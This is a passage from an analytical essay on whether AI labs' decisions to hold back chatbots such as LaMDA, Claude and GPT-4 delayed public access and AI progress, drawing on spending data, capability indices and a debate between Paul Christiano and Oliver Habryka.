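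More than a million people used ChatGPT within five days of its release. The first wave of users, from Japan, crashed the site within hours.

Estimates of ChatGPT's users over the following weeks vary widely. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) says it reached 100 million in January 2023 "according to some estimates". Roose's two sources said it had more than 30 million users after two months and about five million visits a day. Willison considers their number much more reliable, because the higher one came from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Even the lower figure is 300 times the highest guess in the betting pool, although that guess was only for the first week.

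These low expectations make the hurry somewhat puzzling, since a company that expects 50,000 users has little to lose if a competitor gets them first. Altman may have hoped for more than his staff did, though a tenth of the actual reaction would have been only about 100,000 users in the first five days. Perhaps he was thinking of OpenAI's reputation as the leading lab, which mattered to investors, developers and recruits whether or not the public cared about chatbots.

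### Why earlier systems had not caught on

OpenAI's staff had good reasons for their doubts. The public could already try several similar systems in 2022, including Character.AI, a service from two of LaMDA's developers, but none had attracted nearly as much attention as ChatGPT did.

In August, three months before ChatGPT came out, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a later version of the chatbot its researchers had compared with Google's Meena in 2020. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "it was boring because it was made safe" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*). He blamed Meta for being too careful about what the chatbot could discuss. If a user brought up religion, for example, BlenderBot changed the subject, while ChatGPT would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress.

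In November Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work. People found that its summaries of research were often inaccurate and sometimes biased, and Meta withdrew it after three days. ChatGPT's developers had this recent failure in mind while they were deciding whether to launch.

OpenAI's own GPT-3.5 models are the most instructive comparison. Developers had been able to use them through the API for most of 2022.

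| System | Available from | Suited to | Faults and restrictions | Price | How people used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models | Early 2022 | Most writing tasks | Invented facts | Paid, by amount of text | Mainly through developers' software |
| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | Conversation | Avoided sensitive subjects, made some racist remarks | Free | Chat page |
| Galactica | November 2022, for three days | Scientific summaries | Inaccurate and sometimes biased | Free | Web page |
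| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Most writing tasks, with follow-up questions | Invented facts, refused some requests | Free | Chat page |

Quality can't explain most of the difference in public reception between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3.5 models. Schulman said they did not differ much in technical ability on standard tests, but ChatGPT was easier to access and use. OpenAI had never pitched the earlier models to the general public, and developers had to pay for them. With ChatGPT, anyone could open an account, ask questions for free and correct a misunderstanding in the next message. Training also contributed. Fedus said the added examples of conversation had a large positive effect, and Schulman found that ChatGPT was better at guessing what a user wanted.

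BlenderBot 3 was also free and had a chat page, so the interface was not enough either. LeCun's explanation accounts for part of its failure, but he had an interest in blaming caution, because this implied that Meta's technology was as good as OpenAI's. BlenderBot 3 made racist remarks despite its restrictions, and Meta defended it and left it online. ChatGPT was restricted too, since OpenAI had trained it to refuse many requests. The more important difference was probably that ChatGPT could do useful work. On its first day, a software executive had it correct his code, a food blogger asked it for a cookie recipe, and students used it for their homework.

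Meta intended Galactica to be useful, and like ChatGPT it made things up. But Meta had offered it for science, where invented findings are least acceptable, while Altman introduced ChatGPT as an early demonstration with "a lot of limitations". People may also have judged Meta more harshly because of its history. A Google employee told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI seemed newer and had "fewer sins to pay for" than the established companies. This supports Google executives' claim that their company faced a greater reputational risk.

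OpenAI also had more experience of what people wanted. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that the company had spent two years collecting reactions from users of its released models. Lucky timing probably helped too. Image generators had made the public curious about AI that summer, and the launch coincided with NeurIPS, the largest annual gathering of AI researchers, where ChatGPT soon became the main topic of conversation.

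Even the developers could not fully account for the success. "Honestly, we don't understand," Leike said three months later.

### Would an earlier chatbot have had the same effect?

An earlier release by Google or Anthropic might have drawn as little attention as the releases of BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI. The comparison fits LaMDA best, since Google had trained it mainly for conversation and would have released it with strict limits. A free LaMDA in 2021 might have drawn a large audience because of Google's name, but many users might have found it as dull as BlenderBot 3 or as objectionable as Galactica.

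Claude was more like ChatGPT, so it had a better chance of succeeding, but that would have depended on how Anthropic released it. If Anthropic had launched it only to approved customers, as it did in March 2023, the release would have resembled OpenAI's API more than ChatGPT.

Offering a chatbot to everyone for free would have been expensive. Altman said each ChatGPT conversation cost "single-digit cents" in computing. At three cents, a million people holding ten conversations each would cost $300,000, and the bill would grow with the number of users. OpenAI expected to lose about $545 million in 2022, excluding employees' stock options, and could afford this only because Microsoft backed it.

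A quiet launch of Claude would have given some people a capable chatbot sooner, but it might not have alarmed competitors or attracted investors. In that case, holding Claude back delayed people's access to a chatbot without delaying the race between AI labs. This possibility adds to the doubts about Amodei's claim that the decision gave the world more time.

But these failures don't show that an equally good and equally open chatbot would have gone unnoticed, because each of the earlier systems lacked something that ChatGPT had, such as usefulness, a free chat page or a general purpose. In November 2022, OpenAI's staff knew about the same failures and had months of lukewarm reports from their own testers. They concluded that ChatGPT would attract little interest, and most of them underestimated it by a factor of at least 20. Anyone who now predicts that the public would have ignored Claude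 relies on much the same evidence.

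## What ChatGPT's release did to spending, pace and leadership

Within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google announced a competing chatbot and Microsoft put billions of dollars more into OpenAI. It is much harder to tell whether the launch made the best models improve faster. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, before ChatGPT came out, and nobody released a better one until February 2024. If ChatGPT's release date made little difference to how fast the best models improved, holding back a chatbot can't have slowed that improvement much either.

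### The first months

ChatGPT reportedly set off a "code red" at Google, an internal alarm about the threat to its search engine (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). In early February, Sundar Pichai told investors that the public would get Google's latest AI "very soon". Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. "Trusted testers" got it first, and Google planned to open it to everyone within weeks.

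Google built Bard on LaMDA, an existing language model it had considered too risky to release. ChatGPT's success gave Google a reason to accept that risk. Bard gave the public another chatbot but did not advance the state of the art, because GPT-4 already existed.

In April 2023, Google also merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. According to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), DeepMind had worked for years without pressure to add to Google's profits but is now central to the company's main products. The merger may have affected the frontier more than Bard did, because it let Google use both groups' researchers and chips on the same models.

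Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, ten times the size of its earlier deal. But OpenAI was already raising a large sum when it launched ChatGPT, and the two companies had been partners for years. ChatGPT's popularity may have increased the amount or sped up the deal, but Microsoft would probably have invested heavily without it.

### Hassabis's wish to keep AI in the lab

Hassabis told *The Guardian* that he would have preferred a slower start. If he had had his way, he said, "we would have left it in the lab for longer". He would have done more projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and perhaps cured cancer. *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) summarises the interview, and Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025) reproduces the passage.

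Hassabis held a similar view before ChatGPT, though his lab's loss of the lead gave him an obvious reason to express it afterwards. In November 2022, a few weeks before the launch, he told a *TIME* journalist that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", as Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He also compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding something dangerous.

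Hassabis preferred to put science ahead of consumer products in using the technology, but that doesn't imply that the models would have improved more slowly. DeepMind could have kept building stronger models without releasing them, as it had with Gopher. He also had no control over OpenAI, so DeepMind's restraint would have delayed the public release of chatbots only until OpenAI released one.

Hassabis also sees some benefit in the commercial race. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), he said that AI might be "overhyped in the near term" because ChatGPT's success had excited investors. Later, in a Davos interview published as Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*, he called the competition "ferocious" but argued that commercial pressure encouraged good behaviour, because business customers demand guarantees about safety, security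 and how their data is handled. He thought that meeting these demands could be practice for managing more autonomous systems. He runs one of the largest competitors, so he has an interest in both views.

### Spending, computing power and test scores before and after

If ChatGPT's release sped up AI progress, some measure of that progress, or of the resources behind it, should have started rising faster after November 2022. Resources are easier to track over the whole period than model abilities.

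Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. That single rate could mask a modest change in late 2022, but it would fit poorly if the change had been large. Models from either end of the period fit it fairly well. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶. That is an increase of about 1,600 times in just over five years, or a little over fourfold a year.

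ChatGPT could have had a large effect even if the trend continued unbroken, because each step along it costs more than the last. Cottier put GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million, while Amodei expected frontier models in 2024 to cost around $1 billion. Investors might have refused to pay for the later steps if nobody had shown that the public wanted the product. In that case, ChatGPT prevented a slowdown.

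Company spending did change pace. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, the combined capital spending of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year since March 2023 and came close to half a trillion dollars in 2025. Capital spending covers long-lasting purchases such as data centres and the chips inside them.

The data-visualisation site Voronoi gives earlier totals for the same companies without Oracle: $23.8 billion in 2015, $94.2 billion in 2020 and $224 billion in 2024. Spending therefore grew by about 32% a year from 2015 to 2020 and 24% a year from 2020 to 2024. The 70% rate is far above both, though the comparison is rough because the two sources may count spending differently. The period from 2020 to 2024 includes two years after ChatGPT's release, so its low average suggests that the companies did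 not raise their budgets sharply straight away.

John Dinsdale, chief analyst at the market research firm SRG, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch, when "AI fever took hold". He is right about the timing, but we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the spending the launch caused, because these companies also run cloud services and were building data centres long before 2022.

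Sales of AI chips are the closest match in time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the total capacity available has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, and Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of it. Better and more plentiful chips would have helped labs train larger models even if the public had never seen a chatbot. But companies also bought more chips because ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted to use such models, so the launch partly caused the surge, which then contributed to later progress.

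The Epoch Capabilities Index is the longest record of the models' abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about eight points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar change in how long a task AI systems can complete, as measured by the organisation METR, with progress speeding up by 40% in October 2024.

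| Series | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to train frontier language models | About fivefold a year from 2020 | About fivefold a year | None apparent |
| Capital spending of the largest technology companies | 32% a year, 2015 to 2020 | 70% a year from March 2023 | After ChatGPT, probably with a lag |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | No comparable figure | Surge in 2023, then 2.5 times a year | 2023 |
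| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 8 points a year, very uncertain | 8 points a year, then 15 | April 2024 |

The index sped up more than 16 months after ChatGPT came out. One would expect a delay of that length if the launch brought in money that companies then had to turn into data centres, chips and finally models. Epoch offers a different explanation, the arrival of reasoning models, which labs train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two in September 2024, five months after the index sped up, so neither explanation fits the date exactly.

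Comparing types of model supports Epoch's explanation. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, but by only six among other models. If extra money had sped up progress generally, the other models should also have improved faster than the old rate of eight points a year. They improved slightly more slowly, although this may be because labs had moved their best researchers and chips to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

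Money from the boom could have helped labs develop reasoning models sooner, since reinforcement learning on large models takes a lot of computing power. No one has separated this effect from the progress OpenAI and others would have made on reinforcement learning anyway.

The index can't detect a change in November 2022. Epoch extended it back only to December 2021, less than a year before ChatGPT, and warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The analysis in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* starts in 2023. Even the later change may partly be an artifact of measurement. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. It adds that researchers choose tests with existing models in mind, so the index and METR's measure could share a distortion and falsely appear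 to confirm each other.

There is little sign that progress sped up in at least the first 15 months after ChatGPT's launch. The best publicly available model was surpassed only once before 29 February 2024, by GPT-4, which had been trained before ChatGPT's launch. Labs may have made faster progress in private, but extra spending in 2023 did not quickly produce a better public model.

### Whether an early start uses up later progress

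Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that an early burst of progress partly replaces later progress instead of adding to it. Critics had objected that RLHF research made AI more useful and profitable, and so made dangerous systems arrive sooner.

He replied that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He made the same argument about model size. Labs that put off building larger models later start from a lower level of spending, which leaves more room for a sudden increase. He would therefore rather the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion.

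Christiano also expects most of the useful safety research to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so time gained before then is less useful. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

Christiano's essay is about a training method, but in the comments he and Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, applied the argument to ChatGPT's release. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment in making models more capable, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano thought this estimate was far too high. He argued that ChatGPT had such an impact because people did not know how good language models had become, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

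Habryka defended the figure with a rough calculation. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and supposed that about half of that sum could vary from year to year. He attributed half of this variation to the success of particular products:

$200 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion, and $500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $125 billion

ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the variation due to products, which seemed reasonable to Habryka for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. Adding $10 billion to a total that large is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept.

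Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner such an increase would bring AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Christiano estimated one to two weeks if the increase lasted, and less than a week if it affected only a single year. Including all other effects, he guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that investment prompted by ChatGPT would go to AGI research more directly than most AI investment, making each dollar three to five times as effective, and that there was a small chance of a much larger effect from the race.

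GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, which helps explain the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates. If GPT-4 would have started the same boom by itself, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by 15 weeks, and on Christiano's figures each of those weeks brought AGI forward by between half a day and two days. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks is longer than the head start, so it makes sense only if ChatGPT made a lasting difference, such as a more intense race than GPT-4 would have started later.

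Habryka did expect a lasting difference. He was more worried about additional companies joining the race than about the weeks, and he thought governments would find AI harder to regulate once both Google and Microsoft had committed to it. Another participant replied that big companies sometimes favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and that sudden advances might make voters more willing to support regulation.

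One participant thought Habryka's total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them in 2023. Against that total, $10 billion would be a 20% increase, which would imply a larger effect but is also harder to attribute to one product. Another pointed out that AI companies would not have to rush to make up for lost time, and that none of the time gained would be lost if they agreed to continue slowly once everyone understood the technology. This objection is sound in principle, but no lab could bring about such an agreement by holding back its own chatbot.

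Spending grew to a scale that neither estimate allowed for. In 2025 five companies spent about as much on capital projects as Habryka's highest guess for all AI investment in 2023. If ChatGPT caused even a twentieth of that spending, its effect in that year alone was more than twice his $10 billion. Christiano could answer that the spending would have followed GPT-4 or some other product a few months later. The figures can't settle this, because they don't show what companies would have spent without ChatGPT. They also show no sign so far of a slowdown that would offset the early burst, since spending and test scores both rose faster after 2023.

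Commercial success might slow research in another way. Hassabis told Albergotti that commercial pressure now leads labs to share less of their work, and that they have to divide their chips between training new models and serving users. Memory chips were also in short supply. Hassabis thought somewhat slower progress "may be a good thing". Albergotti concludes that the success of today's systems could delay what comes after them.

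People at other labs usually told Albergotti that secrecy made no difference to progress, because researchers change employers so often that ideas spread anyway. Hassabis disagreed but did not say how much difference secrecy made. If he is right, OpenAI's launch may have sped up work on chatbots while slowing the search for something better.

### Who has led since 2023

A lab that lets a rival release first could lose its lead in technology, with the public or in business, and it might recover some of these much sooner than others. The technical lead is the easiest to track. Epoch AI recorded every model that topped its index between GPT-4's release and June 2026. GPT-4 stayed there for 352 days. None of the next 17 leaders lasted 100 days, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

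According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model changed 17 times after GPT-4 lost the lead. This count overstates how close the competition between companies was, because OpenAI often replaced its own model. Epoch's release dates and scores give a rough record by company.

| Dates | Company with the top score | Leading models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
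| February to June 2024 | Anthropic at first | Claude 3 Opus, then at least one other | 112 |
| June to September 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| September 2024 to March 2025 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| March to April 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 22 |
| April to November 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| November to December 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
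| December 2025 to June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro and its successors | More than 170 |

OpenAI therefore had the top public model for roughly four-fifths of the period. Releasing ChatGPT first may have helped it stay ahead by bringing in money, researchers and user data. But GPT-4 accounted for the largest share of that time, and OpenAI had trained it before releasing ChatGPT.

Holding back a chatbot in 2022 did not stop Anthropic or Google from later taking the technical lead. Anthropic took it 15 months after ChatGPT came out and less than a year after its own first limited commercial release of Claude. Google led for a few weeks at a time in 2025.

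Many of these leads were also too small to mean much. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch later revised the scores, and its table shows GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, with an uncertainty range of about 158 to 170 for both models. If Epoch counted only differences larger than the uncertainty, several leads would last longer. The index also covers only models that Epoch has been able to score, so it can miss stronger systems inside the labs.

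Another index gave a different order in early September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and compares AI models, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Meta ranked third among the labs, ahead of Google, although Albergotti had written in January that Google seemed to be pulling ahead of the rest.

OpenAI's lead with the public began much more suddenly. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT averaged about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023, more than twice as many as in December. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw the report. Even if the UBS figure was too high because of SimilarWeb's data, OpenAI had a huge audience before Google or Anthropic opened a rival chatbot to everyone.

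ChatGPT's audience did not depend on it having the best model. It became popular with GPT-3.5, and people who already have an account and know how a product works have little reason to switch to one that scores a few points higher on a test. This fits Amodei's remark that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI, since a higher test score in 2024 did not bring the company ChatGPT's audience.

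Google had a better chance of winning users back, because it could put its chatbot, Gemini, into products people already used. Albergotti mentions Gemini's addition to Gmail and a deal with Apple as signs of Google's progress. Losing the consumer lead may be less permanent for a company with this reach than for a start-up.

A chatbot with a large audience can still be a weak business, because every conversation costs money to run. In January 2026, while the cost of developing and running models was rising steeply, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. Hassabis told Axios that Google had no such plans for Gemini and felt no immediate pressure to decide. Google could afford to wait because it had income from search advertising, the business that chatbots had seemed to threaten in 2022. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, so it depended less on being widely known.

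## How much delay the cases show

A holdback can delay public access only until somebody else releases something comparable. The table measures each delay from the earliest date the lab might have released its system. Since most systems needed more preparation after that date, the true delays were probably shorter.

| Lab and system | Earliest possible release | Main reason for waiting | First comparable public release | Longest delay | Did the lead change? |
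|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | February 2019 | Fear of misuse | Two students at Brown University, August 2019 | 6 months | No |
| DeepMind, Gopher | December 2020 | Fear of harmful uses | OpenAI's GPT-3, already open to approved applicants | Little or none | No |
| Google, LaMDA | May 2021 | Safety, reputation and perhaps revenue | Character.AI, September 2022 | 16 months | Yes |
| OpenAI, DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Safety measures, perhaps too few chips | Midjourney, July 2022 | 3 months | Yes |
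| Google, Imagen | May 2022 | Misuse and stereotypes | Midjourney, July 2022 | 7 weeks | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude | June 2022 | Fear of a race, safety testing | OpenAI's ChatGPT, November 2022 | 6 months | Yes |
| OpenAI, chatbot based on GPT-3.5 | Some months before November 2022 | Little enthusiasm | OpenAI itself, November 2022 | A few months | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | August 2022 | Testing and preparation | OpenAI itself, March 2023 | 7 months | No |

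GPT-4 is the clearest case of a lab delaying public access for as long as it chose. Nobody released a better model until February 2024, so no rival cut the wait short. LaMDA's 16 months is the longest delay in the table but also the most doubtful, because it applies to an entertaining conversation partner, not a chatbot that could do what ChatGPT did.

### Four alternatives to November 2022

Four imagined changes to the history show how much each decision could have mattered. The ranges are calculated here from the known dates. No company or researcher has published them, and several depend on guesses about when a system was ready.

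If Anthropic had released Claude in mid-2022, a capable chatbot would have arrived zero to six months before ChatGPT, depending on when the company could have served the general public. A six-month delay looks unlikely, because Anthropic had only about 40 people in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), and had set aside its latest funding for infrastructure to study models.

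In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that the company had delayed the first Claude by "roughly six months" because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. Claude was released on 14 March 2023, so without the delay it could have come out in mid-September 2022, two and a half months before ChatGPT. Holding it back could therefore have delayed the public arrival of such chatbots by at most two and a half months. During the other three and a half, Anthropic was only falling further behind. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, likewise observes that keeping Claude private could do little to slow OpenAI once ChatGPT was out.

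The March release, however, was open only to approved users. A similar release in September would not have given the general public a chatbot, but it might have prompted OpenAI to do so. In November, OpenAI launched a product about two weeks after hearing a rumour. If it had taken a month to respond to a real launch in mid-September, ChatGPT would have come out in mid-October, six weeks early. A delay of six weeks to three months therefore seems most likely.

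**Google releases LaMDA in 2021.** Suppose first that LaMDA counts as a capable chatbot and Google had opened it to the public between May and December 2021. Character.AI's chatbots must then count too, since two of LaMDA's developers built them and they were about as good. By this looser standard, the public first got a capable chatbot in September 2022, and Google's decision not to release LaMDA caused a delay of 9 to 16 months. Measuring to ChatGPT's launch instead would give 11 to 18 months, but would hold Character.AI to a stricter standard than LaMDA.

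If LaMDA does not count as a capable chatbot, releasing it in 2021 could only have helped Google build one sooner. OpenAI published its method for training models to follow instructions in March 2022. If Google had needed three months to apply it to a chatbot that people were already using, it would have had a capable one in June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT. The three months are a guess, and Google might have learned little from its early users, so the estimated delay ranges from zero to six months. Not counting LaMDA as capable is the better reading, because its training had aimed at good conversation and Pichai considered it too toxic to release.

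If Anthropic had had no chatbot, OpenAI would have heard no rumour of one in November 2022. Reuters reported that OpenAI had considered launching in March 2023, which would have made the public wait three and a half months longer. But OpenAI might have launched in December anyway, so the added delay ranges from zero to three and a half months.

OpenAI could also have missed its March date. The delay would then have been at most about nine months, because Pichai's longer estimate implies that Google would have launched a chatbot by about August 2023.

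In this alternative, Anthropic still exists but has no chatbot. If its founders had instead stayed at OpenAI, where Amodei was vice president of research, OpenAI might have built its assistant sooner.

**If no lab had held back**, the public would have had a capable chatbot as soon as any lab had one ready. If LaMDA counts as capable, the delay is again 9 to 16 months. If it doesn't, Claude might have come out as early as June 2022, and OpenAI could probably have released its own shelved chatbot at least a month earlier than it did. That makes the delay one to six months. Google's and Anthropic's delays don't add up to a year, because neither chatbot would have come out before June and the public needed only one of them.

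This last range may be too low, because a public release of Meena in 2020 might have led every lab, not only Google, to start work on a capable chatbot earlier. Nobody can reliably estimate how much earlier.

| Alternative | Public arrival compared with what happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude in mid-2022 | 0 to 6 months earlier, most likely 1½ to 3 |
| Google releases LaMDA in 2021, and it counts as capable | 9 to 16 months earlier |
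| Google releases LaMDA in 2021, and it does not count | 0 to 6 months earlier |
| Anthropic has no chatbot | 0 to 3½ months later |
| No lab holds back, and LaMDA does not count | 1 to 6 months earlier |

### How Claude could both delay and hasten chatbots

Holding Claude back instead of releasing it in the summer of 2022 may have delayed chatbots by months. But they may still have arrived about three and a half months earlier than they would have if Claude had never been built.

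| What Anthropic does | When the public gets a capable chatbot |
|---|---|
| Builds Claude and opens it to everyone | End of August 2022, if it is ready |
| Builds Claude and keeps it private, but OpenAI hears of it | 30 November 2022 |
| Builds Claude and keeps it completely secret | About March 2023 |
| Does not build a chatbot | About March 2023 |

Amodei's statement that the world probably gained a few months compares the first two rows. It fairly describes the choice he faced that summer, when Claude already existed. Comparing the second row with the last shows whether Anthropic as a whole slowed the arrival of chatbots, and Anthropic probably did not.

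The third row assumes that Anthropic would have kept waiting for another lab to release a chatbot first. One person who discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, before anyone knew how popular a chatbot would be, later recalled getting that impression.

The March date is the weakest part of the comparison. If OpenAI would have launched in January instead, the dates in the last two rows change to January, and both the head start that Claude gave chatbots and the extra gain from secrecy shrink to a month or two. With either date, Anthropic's holdback still looks like a delay compared with an early launch.

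### Common patterns, and the differences between labs

By 2022, most labs that held back a system had a competitor a few months behind them. The labs also kept building stronger models while they waited. OpenAI trained GPT-4 while its chatbot was attracting little interest inside the company, and Anthropic and DeepMind continued their research in private. The holdbacks therefore affected public access much more than model development.

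Google and Anthropic both stopped holding back their chatbots because another company launched one, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-4 for roughly as long as it had planned. A lab that intends to wait until a rival launches has not set the length of its own delay, which lasts only until the least cautious company with a working system releases it.

The labs' different motives would have mattered more if ChatGPT had not appeared. Google feared embarrassment, which deters a lab less as its chatbot improves. Anthropic feared starting a race, and better training would not have removed that fear. OpenAI only doubted that anyone would want its chatbot, so a rumour about a competitor was enough to persuade it to release one.

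Secrecy had a less obvious effect. Google published papers about Meena and showed LaMDA on stage, yet there is no evidence that OpenAI hurried to release a chatbot in response. Anthropic said nothing in public about Claude, but a rumour about it led OpenAI to rush out a chatbot in two weeks. The prospect of a launch seems to have alarmed OpenAI. It had known for years that Google had a chatbot, but Google kept refusing to release it.

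The size of the lead limited the delay in every case, and leads have remained short. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic held back its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June. Amodei wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting such flaws.

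In November 2026 Amodei said that the gap between American AI companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to twelve months (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He had a reason to stress how close the competition was, because he was explaining why a six-week delay was a real concession. But if he is right, a lab that holds back alone today can delay its American rivals' customers by about as much as Anthropic could in 2022.

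### Whether someone else would have done it anyway

A common argument against holding back is that someone else will release the same thing anyway. This was largely true of chatbots in late 2022. Several companies had large language models, OpenAI had published the training method that March, and at least three labs had working chatbots. If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT, Google would probably have released something similar within a year.

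Even if a rival would have launched a chatbot anyway, holding one back still causes a delay until the rival launches. If that takes three months, the delay is three months. Going by the known cases, the public waited 16 months for someone else to match LaMDA, and those who did were two of the people who had built it. Without their work at Google, it might have taken longer.

A more general weakness in the argument is that the people involved overlapped, so OpenAI and Anthropic were not independent attempts at the same invention. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* notes that all seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Several of them had helped to build GPT-3. When Anthropic held back Claude, the "someone else" who went first was OpenAI, which used a model series Anthropic's founders had helped to start and was responding to news of Anthropic's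 new chatbot.

Rivals may also catch up only because a leader has shown them what works. When OpenAI had early success with reasoning models, Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers onto them around late 2024, according to three people cited by Inside Retail. Other labs had probably been thinking about similar methods already. But if even one of the strongest labs changed its priorities after seeing OpenAI's results, the date it caught up is weak evidence of when it would have got there by itself.

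Some critics of the argument go further and say that very few labs, or even very few people, drive progress at the frontier. One participant in an online discussion thought that OpenAI might have been the only lab that wanted to keep scaling up language models, and that without it the field could have neglected them for years. Cottier estimates a much shorter delay of six months for GPT-3 and scaling laws. That estimate assumes that OpenAI did the research and kept it secret, so it doesn't directly answer the claim, but it suggests that other labs were closer to the idea than the participant thought.

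Another participant argued that AGI could be delayed by five to ten years if Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all stopped, because most other developers either copy them or pursue methods that will not work. If so, today's short gaps between labs understate the possible delay. Chinese labs may be less than a year behind while they can learn from American models, but might take many years to make the next advance without them. A third participant thought the promise of language models was now too obvious for such a long delay, and that others would replace the three labs after a setback of a year or two.

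Even if the higher estimate is right, one lab may not delay a capability by years by stopping. Suppose, hypothetically, that three leading labs would reach some capability in January, March and May, and that everyone else would need another five years. If only the first lab stopped, the capability would still arrive in March.

| Who stops | First lab to reach the capability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
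| Nobody | The first lab, in January | None |
| The first lab | The second lab, in March | 2 months |
| The first and second labs | The third lab, in May | 4 months |
| All three labs | An outsider, five years after May | 5 years and 4 months |

The third lab to stop seems to add five years of delay, but only because the other two have already stopped. If it stopped alone, it would delay nothing. The participant who estimated five to ten years agreed, and valued one lab's stopping mainly as a step towards all three stopping.

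The estimate is also for AGI, and a similar agreement in 2022 would probably have delayed chatbots by much less. Even if Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had all kept their chatbots private, others could still have built one. Character.AI had already opened its service to the public, and Meta had a model of GPT-3's size and a record of releasing imperfect systems. OpenAI had published its training method, so Meta or another company could have turned such a model into a capable chatbot without inventing anything new.

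## Whether slowing down alone is worth its cost

A lab that holds back alone usually delays a capability only until the next lab reaches it. Even a few months' delay can be worthwhile if people use the time well. But a lab that waits too long gives up its place at the frontier, and the lab that replaces it may be less careful.

### What a lab gains and what it gives up

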